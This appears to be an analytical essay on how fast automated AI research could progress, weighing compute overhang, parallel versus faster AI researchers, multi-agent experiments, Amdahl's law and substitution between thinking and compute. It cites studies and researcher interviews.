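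Two things could make the start less sudden. Slightly weaker models will already have been running on the same chips, so the new AI will replace an existing digital workforce. The new AI may also need long reasoning or many attempts to reach human level. If it used 100 times as many tokens per task as Denain and colleagues assumed, the estimate of 7 million workers would fall to 70,000.

### Do better algorithms depend on bigger computers?

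Recent work on the history of language models suggests that missing ideas and missing hardware are hard to separate as obstacles, because some ideas work well only on large computers. The argument from speed treats the two obstacles as separate.

According to an influential 2024 estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of this gain. They took a small modern language model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same performance. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change of basic design, made training 7.9 times more efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains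 would have predicted 21.7 times. Even after they included other researchers' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

Their proposed explanation is that the gain from some innovations grows with the size of the training run. The most important is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, a transformer needed 6.3 times less computing power than an LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. These figures imply that the transformer's advantage grows about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in training compute.

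Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training budgets of 2023, about 10<sup>22</sup> operations. At that scale, switching to an early form of the transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain. Dividing computing power better between larger models and more training text adds a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else adds 2.6-fold. These multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two innovations, whose value depends on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

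If this is right, researchers could overlook a crucial idea because it does little on the computers they have, and a lack of hardware would then look like a lack of insight. The software would also be less likely to arrive long after sufficient hardware, because developers would discover and test it on the largest machines of the day.

The evidence is suggestive but limited. Anson Ho points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the conclusion extrapolates the trend by a factor of more than 100,000. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to examine the same question in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) but had too little data on existing models.

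There is also evidence of fast progress on small models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. That is about 2.5-fold per year for a fixed and modest level of performance. Part of the difference from Gundlach and colleagues' result may come from programs that keep chips busier, which save time but don't reduce the number of operations that Gundlach and colleagues counted.

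Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless accept that algorithmic progress has favored large training runs, and they illustrate what this could mean with a simple formula. Researchers usually assume that capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. In an extreme alternative, capability equals *T* multiplied by whichever of *A* and *T* is smaller. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to exploit the better algorithms. Raising *T* to 100 while *A* stays at 100 increases capability to 10,000.

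They also offer a reason why this might not always hold. Developers expected to have more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would use it well. A company that couldn't get more chips might look for different methods. This may also explain why AI has never been limited purely by hardware, with the right methods known and only the computers missing. Researchers have little incentive to invent algorithms that they can't run and therefore can't test.

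DeepSeek-V3 may be an example of methods adapted to scarce hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* notes that export controls limited the model's Chinese developer's access to the best chips, but that the final training run needed only 2.8 million chip-hours. That was still a very large run by the standards of a few years earlier, so it doesn't show that good ideas remove the need for large computers.

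Data may be a separate bottleneck. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10<sup>19</sup> training operations, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. They tested the models mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions, and they suspect that careful text selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They think better designs were valuable mainly because they let developers train much larger models without the process breaking down.

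Ho thinks data and scale both matter. His best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. He also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale. To that extent, the bottleneck was something other than hardware, though not necessarily a missing insight.

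### A surplus without idle chips

Developers have enough hardware to run many copies of their models, but they are already using most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the GB200 and GB300 chips that existed at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model whose weights are public. At Steinhardt's rate, that equals the thinking of about 60 million to 2.4 billion people. The lower figure is for requests with 128,000 tokens of earlier text, which can easily build up when an agent works on a long project.

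This capacity is growing about 3.4-fold per year, while several measures of demand are growing about tenfold. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as engineers at Meta or Apple do, they alone would need 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second. Anthropic has reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and encouraged them to use its models at other times. The demand figures are uncertain because they mix small models with large ones, but they suggest that chips for running models are becoming scarce.

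Such a shortage doesn't eliminate the overhang, since a company can move chips from customers to its own AI researchers, and will do so if the research is worth more than the lost sales. OpenAI may have begun doing something like this within its research budget. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

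How long a surplus lasts depends on how much room the physical infrastructure leaves, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models as a variable called headroom. When headroom is 8, data centers and power supplies stay ahead of the software throughout. With less headroom, they can become the limit before or after human-level AI arrives. The headroom values are assumptions chosen to compare scenarios.

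The leading developers can also look for hardware outside their own data centers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) finds that most of the world's AI computing power goes to other uses, such as smaller developers' models, recommendation systems and image generation. A company with the first human-level AI could outbid many of the current users. But OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding quickly and may absorb much of this capacity within a few years. After that, they could add copies of their AI only as fast as manufacturers produce chips and utilities supply power to new data centers.

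## One fast researcher or many slower ones

A company that can run either many copies of a human-level AI or fewer, faster ones should choose more copies to work through a pile of unrelated letters, and faster ones for a 1,000-step proof in which each step depends on the last. Research lies somewhere in between, so the choice depends on how much progress additional researchers add by working in parallel.

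### Why twice as many researchers make less than twice the progress

Two identical chair factories make twice as many chairs as one, but research doesn't work this way, as the economist Phil Trammell explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). If two teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery is worth almost nothing, because everybody can already use the first. The second team helps only if it has a different useful task to work on.

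Dividing research into tasks takes effort, and so does combining the results. A team of 10 people contains 45 pairs who might need to agree on something, and a team of 20 contains 190. Some tasks also can't start until the results of others are in, no matter how many people are available.

Economists often combine these losses in one number, the *parallelization exponent* λ. If *n* times as many researchers work in parallel, progress becomes *n*<sup>λ</sup> times as fast. At λ = 1 nothing is lost, and at λ = 0 extra researchers achieve nothing. At λ = 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 32%, and having 50 times as many makes it about 5 times as fast.

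If nothing else holds them up, workers who are 50 times faster can do the same work in the same order, with the same meetings and mistakes, in a fiftieth of the time. At λ = 0.4, a company would need almost 18,000 times as many ordinary workers to finish as quickly.

Nobody knows the right value of λ for AI research. One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, chose 0.4 as about the harshest penalty they had heard of, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a milder value, λ = 3/4, in this formula:

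growth rate of technology = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

*S* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology, and α is a constant. λ describes how much researchers lose by working at the same time, and the exponent β, which MacAskill and Moorhouse set at 2.4, describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

We can learn little about λ from long-run growth alone. In this formula, if the number of researchers grows by 4% per year, technology can grow steadily only at 4% × λ/β, which is 1.25% with these values. But λ = 0.4 and β = 1.28 would also give 1.25%, so both pairs of values fit the same steady history. If the number of researchers suddenly increased 50-fold, progress would at first become 19 times faster with the first pair and 5 times faster with the second.

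MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that λ may fall as the number of researchers grows, because they could take on the easily divided tasks first. A value that fits today's research might then be too high for a company with millions of AIs.

### When it pays to give up copies for speed

Under Steinhardt's rule, an operator can exchange *k*³ copies of a model for one instance that runs *k*² times as fast. The copies together count as (*k*³)<sup>λ</sup> = *k*<sup>3λ</sup> researchers, and the fast instance counts as *k*². The fast instance therefore counts for more than the copies when λ is below two thirds. The table shows the result for *k* = 5.

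| λ | 125 copies at ordinary speed count as | One instance at 25 times that speed counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 25 | 25 |
| 3/4 | 37 | 25 |
| 1 | 125 | 25 |

The same comparison applies to a large workforce if λ stays constant. Replacing the 1.8 million copies in Steinhardt's example with 14,400 instances that are each 25 times faster would make research 3.6 times as fast at λ = 0.4 but a third slower at λ = 3/4.

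This calculation overstates the value of speed because it leaves out two delays. Sending messages between chips takes time, which may make a 25-fold speedup impossible on a given type of hardware, and researchers also spend time waiting for experiments.

At actual prices, GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode is up to 8 times as fast as the ordinary mode and costs 6 times as much per token, so one fast instance writing for an hour costs as much as 48 ordinary ones. Since 48<sup>0.54</sup> is about 8, a customer gets more research for the money from the fast instance only if λ is below 0.54. The break-even value is 0.57 for Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode and was only 0.34 for the first fast mode of Claude Opus 4.6. These figures assume the maximum advertised speeds. The prices also include any profit the companies make, so the developers themselves may give up fewer ordinary instances for each fast one.

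### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland tried to estimate the combined effect of more, faster and better researchers without choosing a value for λ. They imagined three AI companies with the same total computing power.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
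| Their quality | median of a leading AI company | a leading AI company after rapid hiring | the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AIs do all its research. It has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person. Working around the clock accounts for a factor of three. The remaining speed advantage, at most 17-fold during working hours, comes partly from better coordination and from handing simple tasks to weaker, faster models.

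Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. He argues that if having slower, fewer and less talented workers makes a company ten times less productive, then having faster, more numerous and more talented ones should help by a similar factor. He expects AutomatedCorp to improve AI algorithms at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

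The guess is lower than the formula for λ implies. Even at λ = 0.3, having 50 times as many workers counts as a 3.2-fold increase, and a 50-fold speedup brings the total to about 160-fold, before any gain from talent. A limit other than thinking would have to explain the difference, and computing power is the obvious candidate. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100-years for each year that one of its researchers works, while AutomatedCorp has only one.

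Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge several reasons why the two jumps might not be symmetrical:

- Additional workers may help less as a company grows. They allow for this by giving SlowCorp only 5 times fewer workers than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. This is roughly equivalent to assuming that λ is 0.7 for the smaller jump and 0.3 for the larger.
- A week may be too short for people to get anything started, so part of SlowCorp's disadvantage may have nothing to do with its speed. They suggest allowing it two weeks.
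- The best researchers may matter more than the typical ones. SlowCorp loses its best people, but AutomatedCorp mostly raises everyone else to the level that NormalCorp's best people already have.
- NormalCorp may already have a good balance between workers and chips. A wheat farmer with 100 times less water would lose most of the harvest, while one with 100 times more might gain very little.

Greenblatt doubts that the last point matters much, since the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without making either workers or chips useless. He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans. Their NormalCorp would resemble our SlowCorp, so they could just as easily conclude that faster thinking wouldn't help them, and they would be wrong. The alien comparison is a reasonable answer to anyone who simply assumes that the benefits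 of speed run out at the human level, but it doesn't rebut specific evidence that they do.

A commenter on *Slow corporations* raised a more serious problem. AI companies have adapted their methods to the number of people and chips they have. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and wouldn't know how to use them. If researchers had always been so scarce, developers would have automated more of their testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. In that case, SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less than tenfold. The commenter couldn't guess by how much, so the thought experiment is a weak basis for any particular number.

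Another commenter thought a 10-fold speedup was more likely than a 20-fold one, because 1,000 research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times each. The reply was that AutomatedCorp's workers are also faster and more capable, so the speedup doesn't depend only on how many there are. A third commenter preferred to think of automation as giving researchers more time to think between experiments, and expected the returns on that time to diminish quickly.

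Someone else suggested modeling research as a network of discoveries that depend on one another. If the network is deep and narrow, most discoveries have to be made in sequence, so extra workers help little. If it is wide, researchers can often work around a slow step. The respondent expected to learn more from how AI companies divide their work today and from economists' estimates of λ.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

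Even a low λ allows unlimited progress if there are enough researchers. At λ = 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress 250 times as fast, and a billion times as many would make progress 4,000 times as fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

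He therefore adds a quantity he calls *parallelization technology* to the usual models. It includes everything that helps researchers divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples would be a good simulator of the factory, in which engineers could test many changes at once, and software that lets AI agents work as a team. Whichever is scarcer, researchers or parallelization technology, then limits the amount of useful research.

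Suppose a company has enough chips for 125,000 copies of an AI but can only find useful work for 1,000 at a time. By Steinhardt's rule, it could instead run 1,000 copies at 25 times the speed without losing any useful work. A limit on the number of useful researchers therefore makes speed more valuable, provided the hardware can deliver it and experiments keep up.

Trammell is mainly interested in what happens after AI automates AI research, when each improvement in algorithms would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. He distinguishes three cases:

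1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the amount of research effort grows. The ceiling never matters, and progress can accelerate as the usual models predict.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than technology in general. Progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

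The usual models compare how fast algorithms have improved with how fast the research effort behind them has grown. If algorithms have improved more slowly, both the usual models and Trammell's predict no explosion. If they have improved faster, the usual models predict one, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how quickly people or AIs get better at dividing up research. He says hardly anyone has studied this.

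AI may initially raise the ceiling on what adding researchers can achieve considerably, because new copies can share code and experimental records without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

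Some computations in an experiment need the results of earlier ones, which limits how fast the experiment can run. A company with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but to shorten a long chain of dependent computations, it needs better technology, such as faster chips. This limit is the strongest reason to care about serial speed in particular.

Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving the same research problem, for a fixed time, to larger and larger groups of AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves. Researchers could see at what group size additional agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way.

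### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Several groups ran experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. In one of the largest, Zhan, Song and colleagues at Microsoft (*Agensh*, 2026) gave up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild existing programs without the original code or internet access. The agents chose their own tasks, shared their findings and merged their work without a manager. Across five difficult programs, a single agent's version passed 19% of the tests on average, while the version built by 128 agents passed 29%. For pandoc, which converts documents between formats, the pass rate was 34% with one agent, 51% with 128 and 55% with 1,024.

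The time needed to reach the same result gives a rough value for λ. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by the 30-minute check, while 8 agents took until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives λ = 0.4. The checks were half an hour apart, so the true value could be quite different.

Another estimate comes from *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), in which agents practiced making toast with a robot and then submitted a program for the task. Two agents with two practice environments needed 9.2 hours to match the score that one agent reached in 14.2. This implies λ = 0.63, close to the break-even value of two thirds. Neither experiment measured λ for AI research, but both estimates fall within the range people usually assume.

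Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the type of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams that had the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, the best teams did 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every type of team did 39% to 70% worse. Coordination used part of the teams' budget, which left less for reasoning. No single λ can describe both tasks, and research includes work of both kinds.

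Agents that work separately soon find little that is new. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 100 agents on each of 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and code for graphics chips, and kept only the best result. Fifty independent agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100.

If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts is on average about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*) for large *N*. The average best score therefore rises very slowly with *N*, and going from 10 attempts to 100 raises it by only about one standard deviation.

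Agents that share what they learn can do much better than agents working independently. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested both on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. Three communicating agents solved as many games as 13 independent ones, and five solved as many as 33. On one game, 64 single agents all failed, but teams of five succeeded 65% of the time. The teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but independent agents would have needed about four to five times as many tokens as the teams to match their results.

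With small budgets, independent agents did better than teams because the benefits of coordinating hadn't yet made up for the effort it took. Park and colleagues found that teams had no advantage over independent attempts on a set of computer tasks where agents couldn't reliably tell which partial solution was better. Much research has the same problem, since a promising idea may not improve any measurable score for a long time.

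Larger teams don't always help. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that adding agents improved efficiency at first, but coordination costs then led to diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues found that single teams of 100 agents did worse than teams of 64 on all four tasks where they tried both sizes. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Agents in a team tend to copy whoever is ahead, so a large team can settle on one approach too early, while separate teams keep trying different ones.

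In the same experiments, adding a manager made teams worse on the three tasks described, because workers had to wait for the manager and couldn't talk to one another. The Microsoft teams, which also had no manager, kept improving up to 1,024 agents, although going from 128 to 1,024 added only four percentage points. These results support Trammell's idea that the useful number of agents depends on how they organize their work, and that people can raise that number.

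One of Wang and colleagues' tests comes close to directly comparing one fast agent with two slower ones. When they gave an agent 12 hours instead of 6 on a machine-learning task, its average score rose only from 52.0 to 52.7. Two agents working together for 6 hours raised the average by 5.4 points. An agent running at twice the speed would do 12 hours' work in 6 if its tools kept up, so two ordinary agents would beat one fast one on this task. This contradicts the assumption that a speedup always increases progress in proportion.

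The result comes from one task and a fairly small model, and the agent may just have got stuck. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes similar plateaus in long sessions. On one programming problem, agents that communicated with each other and discarded their old sessions finished 15% ahead of parallel agents that kept theirs. Extra time may therefore become more useful as developers improve how agents handle long tasks.

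*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of AI research agents, also found diminishing returns to both time and numbers. Its formula for their performance is

*P* = 100*g*/(*g* + 1), where *g* = α log(γ*t* + 1) log(β*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of agents, *t* is the time they have, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Because *N* and *t* appear inside logarithms, each further doubling of either adds less in relative terms. If this pattern held for research in general, a company would do best with a mixture of more agents and faster ones.

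The evidence on AI research itself is mixed. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, four parallel agents did no better than one at improving the training of a small language model, although they helped on the other three tasks. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports gains on a similar problem from agents that formed separate teams for the model's design, its training schedule and its optimizer (the method that adjusts its weights). The seven improvements they found covered many parts of the training process. Parallel agents probably help more when they divide up the possibilities than when they all search in the same places.

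The most impressive result from a large number of agents is a mathematical proof about fluid motion. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how an internal model settled a question that had been open for roughly 90 years by proving that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, with speeds that grow without limit. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages.

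If 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each wrote about 13 million tokens. At Steinhardt's rate, that is about 430 hours of human thought, or 11 weeks of full-time work. Together, the agents did the equivalent of roughly 2,200 years of full-time work. So a very hard problem did not need one continuous line of thought lasting decades, at least for a model that had already learned from existing mathematics.

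OpenAI didn't run the same model with fewer or faster agents, so nobody can calculate λ from this result. The work also had to be done in stages. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then reassigned agents from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. It also collected useful ideas from separate groups and passed them on, and one of the groups that received this help found the proof.

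## What fast researchers still have to wait for

OpenAI's agents could settle a famous question about fluids in 88 hours partly because a proof requires little besides thinking. But AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and a training run takes just as long even if the researcher thinks 50 times faster.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and its researchers spend half that time thinking and programming and the other half waiting for training runs. If they thought and programmed 10 times faster, they would finish in 55 days. At 1,000 times faster, they would still need just over 50 days, so no increase in their speed could more than double the project's pace.

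### Amdahl's law

The general rule is called *Amdahl's law*. If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. As *s* grows, this approaches 1/(1 − *p*), so a project that is 90% thinking can become at most 10 times faster.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument about machines with many processors in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967). According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that about 40% of the instructions in real programs had to run in sequence. He thought programmers might cut that share by half but probably never by two-thirds, so he concluded that parallel machines could run programs at most five to seven times faster. Machines with thousands of processors became useful anyway, largely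 because people gave them bigger problems, in which the sequential part took a smaller share of the time. Research might change in a similar way if thinking took very little time.

Very large speedups leave almost no room for waiting. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI eventually speeds up AI research 2,000-fold. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if today's researchers, working 2,000 hours a year, spend at most one of those hours on things that can't be sped up. Steve Newman calls this "pricing to perfection" in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*.

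The scenario's forecasters had anticipated the objection. In their example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time, and an AI does this no faster than people do but chooses much better experiments. Progress could more than double because each experiment would be more useful. Newman replied that better choices in one activity could not make up for delays in the others, because AI research includes too many different activities, such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs.

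Newman's objections seemed to one commenter to apply to pure mathematics too, yet the commenter expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster if the 1,000 best mathematicians each had a billion copies running 1,000 times faster. In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman conceded that he had misunderstood what the scenario means by a "superhuman AI researcher", but he still found the highest speedups hard to accept. If an AI can do all the thinking in the job quickly, Amdahl's law applies only to the things it has to wait for.

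### What doesn't speed up with thought

In AI research, fast researchers mainly have to wait for training runs, but they also wait for software. Slow tools are probably one reason GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode speeds up whole tasks much less than it speeds up writing. Engineers can shorten many of these delays, since most tools were built for people, who don't notice a half-second wait.

Physical work is harder to speed up. *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence*, a 2026 opinion article in News India Times, points out that a cure for cancer requires experiments on living systems, which take years to respond. A more intelligent researcher might choose better experiments, but each one would take as long as before. The article also cites a historian's calculation that Los Alamos, where physicists designed the atomic bomb, accounted for 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while the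 plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%. These figures measure cost, not time, but the physicists couldn't test a bomb until the plants had made the material for it.

People's decisions can be a bottleneck too. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent months tuning the training of a small language model by hand, then let an agent work on it for one night. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that the agent found improvements he had missed. Karpathy concluded that researchers should stop supervising each step wherever they have an objective measure of success. He was less optimistic about work that is hard to measure.

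Most AI research hasn't reached that point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. An agent that fails may have to wait for a person. If an agent that thinks 50 times faster than people gets stuck in the evening and nobody looks at its work for 16 hours, it loses 800 hours of subjective time, or 20 working weeks.

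Finally, fast researchers have to wait for the training that gives models new skills. People learn as they work, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes to help it remember facts and earlier results, but it usually has to wait for the next version to gain deeper skills. If a new version takes three months to train, a model that thinks 50 times faster than people spends more than 12 subjective years with the same trained skills.

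This matters little if the model already has the skills it needs, as OpenAI's model apparently did for the fluid proof, but it matters more when researchers have to master something new before they can take the next step. An AI could write 50 times faster than a person on such problems and still learn more slowly.

How quickly models learn also depends on what they learn from. In mathematics and programming, a developer can have a model generate problems and keep the answers that pass a check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives the example of AlphaZero, which mastered chess in four hours of training by playing enormous numbers of games. In fields without such quick checks, AI needs to learn more from each example, which the article says will probably take new methods. AI researchers might find those methods, but they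 would have to rely on the slower kind of learning while they searched.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, replaced each person at their company. They asked how much faster a large project of theirs would have gone, and how much faster AI progress as a whole would go.

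The answers to the second question came as times, such as ten years of ordinary progress in four. The table converts them into speedups.

| Researcher | One past project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times for the first 3 years' worth of progress, 2 to 2.5 for 10 years' worth, 3 for 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times for 5 years' worth |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 20 times for 60 years' worth |
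| 4 | 10 times | 10 times for 3 years' worth, 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times for 3 years' worth, 5 to 10 for 10 |

The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but none of the researchers expected progress to be even 30 times as fast. Most thought the main obstacle would be the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their own company already had to wait for chips.

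The interviewees disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4's figures imply a tenfold speedup at first but only about a twofold one after that. One interviewee said the speedup might shrink because the company would use up the easy improvements and then need more computing power to find others. Researcher 5 instead expected later years' worth of progress to take less time than the first three.

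The researchers also estimated how much the company could gain by wasting fewer experiments. Researcher 3 thought that running experiments at smaller scales would speed up experimental work tenfold, and avoiding all bugs another two- to fivefold. Researcher 1 put these gains at 5% and 30%. Small experiments would benefit most, since much of what they require is people's programming time. But some methods only work at large scale. One researcher suggested that training with human feedback, which improved GPT-3 and GPT-4, might do nothing for GPT-2, so small experiments might not have shown its benefit.

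Researchers also disagreed about how well AIs could choose experiments. One thought competent people already choose about as well as anyone could, because noisy results limit what they can learn from past experiments. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the AI company would run more of those.

The estimates don't fit together well. Researcher 5's highest gains for four improvements (fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better use of resources) multiply to only 1.5, far less than the overall speedup of 3 to 10. Researcher 3's lowest gains for the same four multiply to 400, far more than the overall speedup of 20. Some of the gains may overlap, and others may be missing from the list, but these numbers are closer to guesses than calculations.

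The scenario was also generous in giving the company free extra chips to run its AI workers while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. A real company would have to divide its chips between AI workers and experiments. But the interviewees pointed out that so many workers could earn money to buy more chips or design better ones. Forethought found the five researchers through its interviewers' own contacts and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress.

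### How well thinking can replace computing power

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of waiting is fixed, but several of the interviewees expected better thinking to reduce it. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. Applied to AI research, their standard formula is

*F* = (γ*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

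*K* is the computing power available for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *F* is the resulting research effort. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much computing power matters compared with thinking. If both inputs double, *F* doubles.

Suppose *K* and *L* both equal 1 today and have equal weights. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term *L*<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks toward zero as thinking increases. With computing power fixed, research effort can never exceed 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup> times today's level. At σ = 0.5, the formula is identical to Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting, and the ceiling is 2. Research effort has no ceiling if σ is 1 or more.

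| σ | Highest possible speedup | Speedup with 900 times as much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 17 |
| 1 | no limit | 30 |
| 2.58 | no limit | 300 |

In the last column, faster researchers and more researchers count the same, with no deduction for the losses from working in parallel. On this basis, Forethought's overall range of 2 to 20 times corresponds to σ between 0.5 and about 0.93. Near 1, small increases in σ raise the ceiling from 32 to more than 1,000 and then remove it.

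Epoch AI argued that a shortage of computing power could soon stop a software intelligence explosion. It based the argument on an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, which economists had estimated for labor and capital in American manufacturing. A factory is a questionable model for an AI company, so an estimate from AI research itself would be better.

### One set of data, two opposite answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from how AI companies spent their money. If researchers' pay rises *n*-fold relative to the price of computing, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its computing power per researcher by a factor of *n*<sup>σ</sup>, so a higher σ implies a stronger response to prices.

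Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their baseline model gave a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and computing power were strong substitutes. Their second model, which replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, additional thinking achieves nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

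A hypothetical example shows how the same behavior can produce both answers. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, the price of computing halves, and a company gives each researcher ten times as much computing power. This is a very strong response to a modest price change, and it implies a σ of about 3.3, because 2<sup>σ</sup> must equal 10.

Now suppose that the largest training runs have also become ten times bigger, and that only experiments of about that size are useful. Each useful experiment then costs five times as much, but the company still runs the same number per researcher. The higher price doesn't affect its choice, so σ is zero.

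The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both. The baseline model is based on better data, but adding the size of the largest training runs to the equation changes σ, which shouldn't happen if the baseline model is correct.

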